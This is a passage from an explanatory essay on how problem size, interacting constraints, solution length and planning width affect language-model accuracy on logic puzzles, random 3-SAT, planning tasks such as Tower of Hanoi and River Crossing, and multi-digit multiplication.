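Larger puzzles have more cells, so some of this decline would happen even if no cell became harder to fill in. The null model p^n gives a rough estimate of how much. Puzzles in the smallest band have about eight cells on average, and GPT-4o solved 80% of them, which corresponds to about 97% accuracy per cell. At that rate, GPT-4o would solve 68% of the puzzles in the second band and 58% in the third, but it solved 19.6% and 2.5%. The same calculation for o1 predicts 90% in the hardest band, but o1 solved 42.5%.

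Cells aren't independent stages, since a value in the wrong house always displaces another one. But that can't explain such a large gap, so each cell must get harder to fill in as the puzzle grows. Interaction between constraints is an obvious possible cause, but larger puzzles also have longer texts and more deductions to keep track of, and the bands don't separate these causes. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10^7 arrangements, or once solving it in Z3 produced more than about 20 conflicts, and the two numbers tend to rise together.

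### Larger models, more attempts and longer reasoning

Lin and colleagues found that making the model larger helped with easier puzzles, but that the benefit mostly disappeared above a million arrangements. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and solved twice as many puzzles in the smallest band, but neither model solved any in the hardest band.

Repeated attempts helped more, provided there was a way to recognise a correct answer. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of puzzles with a single attempt. With 128 attempts at each puzzle, it produced at least one correct answer for 69.1% of them, but choosing the most common answer raised the score only to about 38%. Asking the model to check its own work raised the single-attempt score to 33.0%, and asking again lowered it to 32.1%. A program could check the answers to these puzzles instead, because testing a finished grid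 against the clues is easy.

Even with a perfect checker, GPT-4o would have failed many of the larger puzzles. If every puzzle in the third band had the same 2.5% chance of success per attempt, 128 attempts would solve 96% of them, but they solved only 49%. As with METR's software tasks, the average success rate combines problems the model can sometimes solve with problems it almost never solves.

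The biggest improvement came from longer reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle before answering, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens of visible reasoning. On puzzles with fewer than 20 Z3 conflicts, o1-preview used roughly 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the number of hidden tokens levelled off, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had reached the limit of its reasoning capacity. This pattern would make sense if each conflict marked a wrong turn that the model, like Z3, had to find and undo. But hidden tokens also increased with the size of the search space, so the increase may just reflect bigger puzzles.

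Scores have risen since then. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) report in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* that the top score on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%. It was set by o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, so the leaderboard isn't a good guide to what the strongest 2026 models can do. Skaisgiris and colleagues also tested much smaller models. Without a solver, and with at most 4,096 tokens per answer, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct solved 55% of the puzzles in the third band, where the far larger Llama 3.1 405B had solved 1.5%. Llama's low score evidently wasn't due to a shortage of parameters.

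The reasoning version of the same Qwen3 model did worse, solving 35.5% of all puzzles compared with 70.9%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning confuses the model. The 4,096-token limit seems a more likely explanation, since o1-preview needed more than that on an average puzzle. The same problem affects their new collection of 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. No model solved more than 1.25% of them without a solver, but gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, used up its allowance of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before giving an answer. It scored zero because the allowance was too small, and we can't tell how it would have done with more.

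### When adding constraints makes a problem easier

Every ZebraLogic puzzle has exactly one solution, so the collection can't show what happens when there are too few or too many constraints, but random 3-SAT problems can. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a set of clauses. Each clause specifies values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value.

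Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, rewrote such problems as food orders for a group. Each dish is a variable that is true if the group orders it, and each guest is a clause. Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so Jay is satisfied if the group orders nachos, orders ratatouille, or leaves out the pie. The group needs one order that satisfies everybody. In the paper's short example, six guests choose from five dishes, and 16 of the 32 possible orders satisfy all six.

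Researchers generate random problems of this kind by picking three variables at random for each clause and tossing a coin for each requested value. The most important number is the ratio of clauses to variables, which is 1.2 in the food example. Large random problems almost always have a solution when the ratio is below about 4.27 and almost never have one when it is higher.

A simple calculation shows why there is a limit at all. Each clause rules out one eighth of all combinations, because it fails only when all three requests fail. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is therefore

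2^n × (7/8)^m

This average drops below one at a ratio of about 5.19. Vorobyev (2026) recounts in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that counting solutions gave one of the early proven upper bounds. The real transition comes at a lower ratio because a few problems with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the average is about 10^40 solutions, yet almost every such problem has none.

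The figure of 4.27 started as a prediction from statistical physics, and most of the mathematics is very recent. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, credit Carenini with proving in 2026 that the transition settles at a fixed ratio as problems grow. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (2026) mentions an alternative proof by OpenAI, and *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) is a more readable account of that proof. Achlioptas and Vorobyev proved that the ratio is at most 4.26678, almost exactly the predicted value, but the highest lower bound Vorobyev lists is 3.52.

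Solvers usually have to search longest near the transition. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) includes a test on 8,000 random problems with 100 or 200 variables. The solver typically hit more conflicts at clause-to-variable ratios from 4.0 to 4.5 than at ratios of 3.5 and below or 5.5 and above. Problems with few clauses have so many solutions that a search soon finds one. When there are many clauses, a wrong choice quickly leads to a contradiction, so the solver needs less work to show that no solution exists. Near 4.27 there are few solutions or none, but a bad early choice may not lead to a contradiction until much later in the search.

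The number of constraints alone can't measure difficulty. A random problem with 100 variables is easy with 300 clauses, typically hardest with about 430, and easier again with 600. A search for a hotel room is also slowest between the extremes. Almost any room will do for a traveller with no preferences, and a travel agent can quickly tell a customer who wants a beachfront suite for €20 that there isn't one.

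Counts of different kinds of constraint aren't comparable either. Longer clauses are easier to satisfy, so the transition comes at a higher ratio. The ratio is 1 for clauses with two requests, and Achlioptas and Vorobyev calculate predicted ratios of 9.93 for four requests and 21.12 for five. In problems made of English sentences, the position of the transition depends on which kinds of sentence the problem uses, according to *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025).

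### Language models on both sides of the transition

If interacting constraints make problems hard for language models as they do for solvers, accuracy should dip near a ratio of 4.27 and be higher on either side. Hazra and colleagues found such a dip. Their study, a successor to *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), used about 5,000 problems with up to ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11. The models had to find a solution or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to around 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse in the hard region, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were on easy problems.

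The written reasoning suggests why. GPT-4o made one choice after another and never went back, like the imaginary agent that got stuck booking a trip. R1 tried a value, followed the consequences, and backtracked when it reached a contradiction. Its failures were often bookkeeping errors, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, treating a value as settled after backtracking had undone it, or stopping before it had tried every branch.

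Hazra and colleagues conclude that inherent hardness explains the failures better than problem size does. A simpler possible explanation for the dip is that solutions become rarer as the ratio rises, so they are harder to find by chance. Ten variables have only 1,024 combinations. On average, about 71 of them are solutions at a ratio of 2 and about 3 at a ratio of 4.27, so a random guess is roughly twenty times more likely to succeed on the easier problem. Consistent with this, most models were more accurate when a larger share of the combinations were solutions, both inside and outside the hard region, though R1's accuracy didn't depend on that share. At high ratios, the right answer is nearly always that no solution exists, and Hazra and colleagues note that models may have learned to give that answer whenever the list of clauses is long.

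*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on larger problems with 75 variables and found a different pattern. Most models called nearly every problem satisfiable, so their accuracy fell from close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 towards zero at ratios of 5 and above, where the problems become easier again for solvers. GPT-5 was one of the few exceptions. It called fewer problems satisfiable as the ratio rose, but the proportion fell far more gradually than the true one.

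Zhang and colleagues then removed the incentive to guess by building pairs of problems. For each pair, they edited an unsolvable problem until it became solvable, making at most three small edits. The first reversed one request in a clause, the second moved a request to a different variable, and the third deleted a whole clause. A model got credit only when it judged both versions correctly.

Random guessing would earn credit for 25% of pairs, and calling every problem satisfiable would earn none. With 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 79%, while the models that don't reason at length mostly scored below 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished.

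GPT-5 stayed highly consistent up to 50 variables when each clause had two requests instead of three, which suggests that the form of the constraints matters as well as the number of variables. Refusing one request in a two-request clause forces the other, so a solver can follow the consequences without much guessing. But two-request problems also become contradictory at a much lower ratio of clauses to variables, so they can be much shorter, and that may explain some of the difference.

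The same constraints can become harder for a model when they are rewritten as a different type of problem. Zhang and colleagues translated their three-request problems into vertex cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. GPT-5's score on pairs with 25 variables dropped from 79% to about 27%. The standard translation makes a problem longer, which may account for part of the drop. In a small test of graph colouring, where linked points need different colours, GPT-5 answered 77% of individual problems correctly but 60% of pairs.

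### Hard for a solver or simply bigger

Models also fail more often on larger problems, even when solvers can handle them easily. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses two-request problems built around a loop of implications that contradicts itself. A solver can detect the contradiction in time roughly proportional to the problem's length. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, recognised all the contradictions in problems with 5 clauses, 96.7% with 20 and 76.7% with 100. One of the Phi reasoning models fell from 83% to zero.

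The loop gets longer as clauses are added, so this decline could come from dependency depth, the amount of text, or both. Es-sebbani and colleagues can separate the two by adding filler clauses unrelated to the loop. They report that accuracy changed abruptly when they altered a problem's structure without changing its size, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. They also checked whether models could support a correct verdict. On one set of solvable problems with ten clauses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "satisfiable" every time but gave a valid solution only 1.7% of the time.

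Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, ran the most direct test of whether models struggle on the same problems as solvers. Each problem describes a network whose links can be on or off, and each junction requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be on. Each link that is on is counted at two junctions, so the junctions' counts must add up to an even number. Verma chose requirements that would make the sum odd, so none of the problems can be solved.

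Half of these networks were ladders, which have a treewidth of 2. The others were expanders, networks so thoroughly cross-linked that their treewidth grows with their size. The two kinds had almost the same ratio of clauses to variables, but at about 60 variables the solver typically hit 5,550 conflicts on an expander and 117 on a ladder. If the same problems were hard for language models, they would score higher on ladders. Llama 3.3 scored 20 percentage points higher on ladders and Mistral Large 3 scored 17 points higher, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 32 points lower. Across the three models the difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

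This is only weak evidence against using solver conflicts or treewidth as a ready-made scale of difficulty for models. The models worked on the smaller networks, where the gap in conflicts is narrower. More importantly, they could hardly do the task. None scored above 53% on either kind of network, and random guessing would score 50%. If a model isn't working through the constraints, they can't make much difference to its score.

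In another of Verma's tests, Llama 3.3 correctly judged that problems equivalent to fitting n + 1 pigeons into n holes had no solution. This kind of solver is notoriously slow on such problems. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7% when Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged. It had probably recognised the usual way of writing the problem.

The pigeonhole problem also shows that a conflict count measures difficulty for only one method of reasoning. A person sees at once that seven pigeons won't fit into six holes, and can see just as quickly that Verma's networks are impossible after noticing that every link has two ends. A solver that can't count has to rule out the possibilities bit by bit. A language model might use either method, so the same problem could take it one step or thousands.

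Size predicts failure in all the studies that varied it. The evidence that models also fail on the problems that require the most work from solvers is much weaker. It comes mainly from Hazra and colleagues' ten-variable problems, where lucky guesses could produce much of the pattern, and from ZebraLogic, where conflicts increase with size. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may search well enough for the effects of size and solver effort to be distinguishable.

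Researchers could run a better test with existing problems. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes a collection of random problems that combines 21 ratios with five sizes, from 16 to 256 variables, so researchers could vary the ratio or the size while holding the other fixed. ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles of each size. Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against conflicts for all sizes together, but comparing puzzles of the same size with many and few conflicts would show whether conflicts predict accuracy beyond what size predicts.

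## Planning puzzles where solution length and constraints come apart

Size and constraints grow together in most logic puzzles, so it is hard to tell which one causes a failure. They are easier to separate in planning puzzles, because some need hundreds of moves under one simple rule and others need about ten moves under rules that restrict every move.

### Three blocks and a hand

A planning problem has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal is true.

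The standard example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some lettered blocks and a hand that can hold one block. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

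1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order matters because each action changes which actions are possible next. An agent that starts by stacking B on C achieves half of the goal in two actions, but it buries A under two blocks, so it will have to take B off again.

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of such problems for testing language models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 solved 6 of 600 Blocksworld problems and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 41. Neither model solved any problem with five blocks or found a correct plan of more than eight actions.

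Two years later, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the model's score fell to 52.8% on "Mystery Blocksworld", a version of the same problems with everything in them renamed. Renaming doesn't change the preconditions, so the constraints can't explain the difference.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are too small to challenge the best current models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces 360 harder problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, including one with a plan of 1,729 actions, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Disguising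 the names in the problems still lowered scores, but less than before. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of the disguised problems and GPT-5 solved 152.

A long plan is therefore no longer a barrier in itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in the Spanner domain but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did especially well in domains where the plans repeat the same pattern of actions.

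Scores also depend on how the experimenters run and grade the test. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49%. Another model judged whether each plan matched a reference plan, so it may have rejected valid alternatives. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same tasks, which suggests that GPT-5.4's low scores reflect its settings or the grading more than its ability to plan.

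### A 31-move puzzle and an 11-move puzzle

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), from Apple, is the best-known comparison of solution length and constraints. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles in different sizes and used a simulator to check every move. Two of them, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, caused most of the later debate.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until the other n − 1 are on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to get back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives

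T(n) = 2^n − 1

Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need at least 11 crossings in a boat that holds two people.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length, solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, where its moves were valid only up to about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of moves rose within each puzzle, but that this pattern did not hold across different puzzles. Models solved over half of the Hanoi puzzles that took around 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that took around ten.

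Compounding errors can't produce this contrast if every move is equally difficult. A model that completes a 31-move solution 95% of the time gets each move right about 99.8% of the time, and at that rate it would complete an 11-move solution 98% of the time. The moves in River Crossing must have been much harder for the model than those in Hanoi.

The safety rule is an obvious reason why a river-crossing puzzle with a short solution can be hard. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent. Of the 64 ways to divide three actor-agent pairs between two banks, only 22 are safe. After the fifth crossing of an 11-move solution, two pairs are on the far bank with the boat and one pair is still waiting. One or two of the four people on the far bank can row back, which gives ten possible crossings, and seven of them break the rule. One of the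 remaining three reverses the previous crossing. The other two each take a complete pair back to the starting side, so the solver has to make a move that looks like a step backwards.

A position in Hanoi has at most three legal moves, and a solver who knows the pattern doesn't have to choose between them. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the other turns, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is.

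### Other reasons the model could have failed

The contrast is good evidence that the number of moves doesn't determine difficulty. It is weaker evidence that interacting constraints do, because River Crossing was harder in other ways too.

One possible explanation is that the model had trouble with the safety rule itself. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude's reasoning about a puzzle with only two pairs. Claude rejected several safe moves because it thought they would leave an actor with the rival agent and without their own, although the actor's own agent was on the same bank. It then broke the rule by sending an agent to the bank where the other agent's actor was alone, and declared the solution correct. A model that misapplies the rule to two pairs is struggling with local difficulty, whether or not it can plan ahead.

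Shojaee and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that the web probably contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They point out that the search space for the 11-move puzzle is far smaller than that of eight-disk Hanoi, where models began to fail. They also warn against comparing difficulty between puzzles without knowing what a model saw in training.

Length also matters in the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, with the first wrong move typically coming after 40 or 50 moves. If the error rate per move had stayed the same, a model that solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 95% of the time would have solved the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) about 66% of the time. Something about the larger puzzle made each move harder, even though the rule was the same.

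Giving the models an algorithm for Hanoi didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the solution, not finding it. Shojaee and colleagues report that an algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a puzzle where the player swaps two rows of checkers that can't move backwards. That result is not very surprising, because the algorithm they provided is a backtracking search that tries every legal move, so a model following it still had to do all the searching.

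### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that long Hanoi solutions might not fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit allows solutions for roughly 12 disks. But the models failed at around eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen therefore suggests that the models stopped before they had to, and cites one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

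That may explain some failures, since Shojaee and colleagues themselves found that models reasoned less once a puzzle became too hard. But it doesn't explain wrong moves in the first fifth of a solution.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. The models evidently knew the method. But writing the program doesn't require tracking 15 disks through 32,767 moves, so it tests a different ability.

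Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. The comparison between 31 and 11 moves still holds, because three pairs can cross in a boat for two.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle ten times. To get around the output limit, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and continued from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

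Splitting the work further can remove these errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each move to a separate agent and collecting answers until one led by a set number of votes. Suppose a model picks the right move 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. With a required lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions, so the whole solution has a 99% chance of being free of errors. But voting can't correct a move that the model usually gets wrong, as Claude seems to have done in River Crossing.

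### A boat for three and a boat for four

The River Crossing results from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are more informative about constraints than the original comparison, because the size of the boat varies while the rule stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, even on the puzzle Claude had failed to solve. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its success rate was lowest and its token use highest with five pairs and a boat for three.

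| Puzzle | Moves needed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost always solved |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solved with little effort |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for 3 | 11 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its worst River Crossing result |
| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for 4 | 197 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reliably solved |
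| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed |

A boat for four makes the puzzle much easier because two complete pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the group can repeat this until everyone is across. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but no actor leaves their agent, so the safety rule never constrains the plan. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so some pairs have to split up, and then each person's position limits where the others can go.

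An 11-move puzzle was harder for the same model than a 197-move puzzle with the same rule, which is the best evidence in these experiments that tightly linked constraints matter more than length. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the hard case to the transition in random logic problems where solutions become rare. But the 197-move puzzle also has a simple repeating solution, which alone may make it easy for a model. A fairer test would use a long puzzle with loose constraints and no such pattern.

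The results changed again with newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed stable on River Crossing, while the other four often collapsed. On Hanoi, though, GPT-5 Pro collapsed at the fourth level, and the generally weaker DeepSeek V3.2 solved it.

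GPT-5 Pro solved River Crossing puzzles that DeepSeek couldn't, but failed a Hanoi puzzle that DeepSeek solved. No single ranking of the puzzles by difficulty fits both models, whether it is based on the number of moves or the constraints. However, Utsho and colleagues count an incomplete answer as a collapse, so GPT-5 Pro may have failed the Hanoi puzzle because it didn't write out a long list of moves it could have worked out.

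### Familiar puzzles

Familiarity with a puzzle can also make a model fail when the constraints are trivial. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a puzzle about four people crossing a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. The modified version raises the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 correctly calculated that the people and their supplies weigh 290 kg, but then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once and described five trips. The original puzzle requires that kind of answer, but the modified one needs only a single crossing.

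One way to control for familiarity is to train models only on the puzzles. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on versions of Apple's four puzzles, some from scratch and some after ordinary pre-training on text. The best one solved 97% of new Blocksworld puzzles of the sizes it had trained on and 81% of larger ones. No model solved any River Crossing puzzles, although River Crossing had more puzzles in the training sizes (630 versus 549) and shorter solutions (an average of 3.5 moves versus 5.9).

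Mannem and colleagues attribute that difference largely to how much of the state a model has to check before each move. A shortage of examples can't explain it. In Blocksworld a model only has to check the top of a stack, while a River Crossing move depends on everyone on both banks. River Crossing also has many more possible moves, up to 175 with five pairs. A score of exactly zero is suspicious, though, since the smallest puzzles take only a few crossings. The models, which had at most 124 million parameters, may have been too small to learn the task at all, or the way the puzzles were written may have caused trouble.

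### Planning width

In planning theory, a problem's width measures its difficulty independently of plan length. The width is defined using a list of milestones, each made up of one or more facts that must be true together. The first milestone is true at the start, and reaching the last one achieves the goal. It must be possible to extend any shortest plan for one milestone into a shortest plan for the next by adding one action. The width is the number of facts in the largest milestone, using the list that makes this number as small as possible. A search that keeps track of combinations of that many facts can solve the problem, and its running time grows exponentially with the width.

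In the three-block puzzle from the start of this section, the first two actions lead to the single-fact milestones "the hand holds C" and "C is on the table". The third action picks up B, but "the hand holds B" can't be the milestone, because the quickest way to make it true is to pick up B at the start, with C still on A. The milestone has to be "the hand holds B and C is on the table". The remaining milestones also need two facts each. A width of 1 is impossible, since the goal takes six actions and no single fact takes more than four to reach. The puzzle therefore has a width of 2.

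The two halves of the goal also interfere with each other, a problem planning researchers call the Sussman anomaly. An agent that starts by putting A on B uses four actions, then has to take A off again to put B on C, and finishes in ten actions instead of six. Starting by putting B on C is no better, because it leaves A at the bottom of the stack.

The conflict disappears if the agent adds a subgoal and works in the order "C on the table", "B on C", "A on B". Each part takes two actions, has a width of only 1, and leaves the earlier parts intact. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) calls such a division a serialization and defines its serialized width as the largest width of any part. According to *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023), a good serialization has parts of small width that a solver can complete in sequence to reach the goal.

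An agent can use the same method for any number of blocks, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. With 477 blocks this may take about 1,900 actions, but each part still has a width of 1. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model often used this strategy, even though it doesn't take shortcuts. The longer plan is easier to find because it avoids the interactions. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Lawsen notes that for Blocksworld it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. Apple asked for the shortest plan, although the simulator accepted any valid one.

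Width would also give Hanoi a different rating from the simple account based on one rule. In the five-disk puzzle, the smallest disk reaches the target peg six times and has to leave it five times, so a solver who tries to place one disk after another keeps having to undo earlier placements. But someone who knows the pattern always knows the next move. In planning theory, such a complete rule is called a policy, and *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* shows that a serialization has width zero exactly when it is a policy that solves the problems.

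Serialized width therefore depends on the subgoals and rules a solver uses, just as Chen and colleagues' count of interacting elements depends on what a learner already knows. This makes width a better description of difficulty than the number of moves, but also harder to apply to an agent. An experimenter can calculate the width for a chosen set of subgoals, but the agent may be using others, and its written reasoning is often the only evidence of which ones it uses.

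## Arithmetic and other problems composed from known steps

Arithmetic avoids part of this difficulty because an experimenter can write out every step of a standard method such as long multiplication. The experimenter can then measure how often a model gets each kind of step right on its own and how often it solves problems that combine many steps. Compositional generalization is the ability to solve new combinations of parts one has already mastered. A model that had it fully would fail on combined problems only about as often as expected from its single-step errors compounding.

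The first tests of this kind used language. SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), asks a neural network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks performed almost perfectly when the experimenters split the commands randomly between training and testing, but very poorly when the test commands required longer action sequences than those in training or used a word that had appeared in training only on its own.

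In the COGS benchmark (Kim and Linzen, 2020), models have to write the meanings of whole sentences in a prescribed notation. A model might see phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects in training, then have to interpret them as subjects. New combinations of familiar structures were harder than familiar structures with new words. But *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of the notation strongly affected the scores, so a model can fail on a new combination for reasons that have little to do with combining structures.

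### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, brought the question to large language models. They represented long multiplication as a computation graph, where the nodes are values and an arrow runs from each value to the results that depend on it. Multiplying 49 by 7 goes like this:

1. Multiply 9 by 7 to get 63. Write down 3 and carry 6.
2. Multiply 4 by 7 to get 28, and add the carried 6 to get 34. Write down 4 and carry 3.
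3. Join the digits to get 343.

This graph has eleven nodes, three for the input digits and eight for the values the solver works out. Its depth, which is the same as dependency depth, is 5 because the longest chain runs through 63, the carried 6, 34, the written 4 and 343. The width, which is unrelated to the width of a planning problem, is meant to reflect how many values a solver has to track in parallel. Dziri and colleagues find each node's shortest distance from an input and count the nodes at the most common distance, which gives a width of 3 here. They also calculate the average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth.

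| Problem | Nodes | Depth | Width | Average parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 × 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 493 × 7 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 49 × 67 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |

An extra digit in the first number mostly makes the graph deeper, because the carries pass through one more column. An extra digit in the second number mostly makes it wider, because it adds a row that the solver can compute independently of the first before adding the two together, which the table counts as one step. Like a long column of additions, multiplication has no interacting constraints, so it tests the amount of work and the arrangement of dependencies without requiring search.

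When Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to multiply two three-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the smallest problems and approached zero on the largest, which had up to five digits in each number. Compounding explains only some of this decline. By the table's count, a three-digit problem has 37 values to work out and a five-digit problem has 101. If GPT-4 had kept the same accuracy per value, it would have solved about 24% of the five-digit problems. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 may not have used long multiplication.

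Training didn't remove the limit. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, and it became nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. When trained on fully worked solutions, it made almost no errors on familiar sizes and failed completely on wider or deeper graphs. Continuing to train for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, didn't help either.

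### Pieces the model has seen before

Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models were matching pieces of each problem to pieces from their training data. For each value in a model's written working, they counted how often that value and the full calculation leading to it appeared in the training data. In 49 × 7, the carried 6 depends only on 9 × 7 = 63, so 39 × 7 and 89 × 7 include the same calculation. The calculation of 34 (4 × 7 plus the carried 6) also uses the 4, so fewer problems share it.

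When models got a problem right, these pieces had appeared much more often in training than when they got it wrong. We would expect this correlation if the models relied on familiar pieces, but frequent pieces may also be easier for some other reason.

When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not practised, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. A model that was following the steps would rarely reach the right product from a wrong intermediate value. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's original training had often included the questions and answers without the steps in between.

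The models also learned shortcuts for parts of the answer. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and models often got that digit right when the rest of the answer was wrong.

### Mistakes side by side and mistakes in a row

Width and depth can both make an answer wrong, but in different ways. In a wide problem, the solver combines the results of many separate calculations, so the chance that all of them are correct falls as in p^n.

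In a deep problem, each calculation starts from the previous result. Suppose that a solver on the right track goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and that one on the wrong track gets back with probability c. The probability s_n of being right after n steps is then

s_n = (1 − ε) s_(n−1) + c (1 − s_(n−1))

and as the chain gets longer it settles at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny, because a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right product by luck. In that case a long chain fails almost every time, just like a wide problem.

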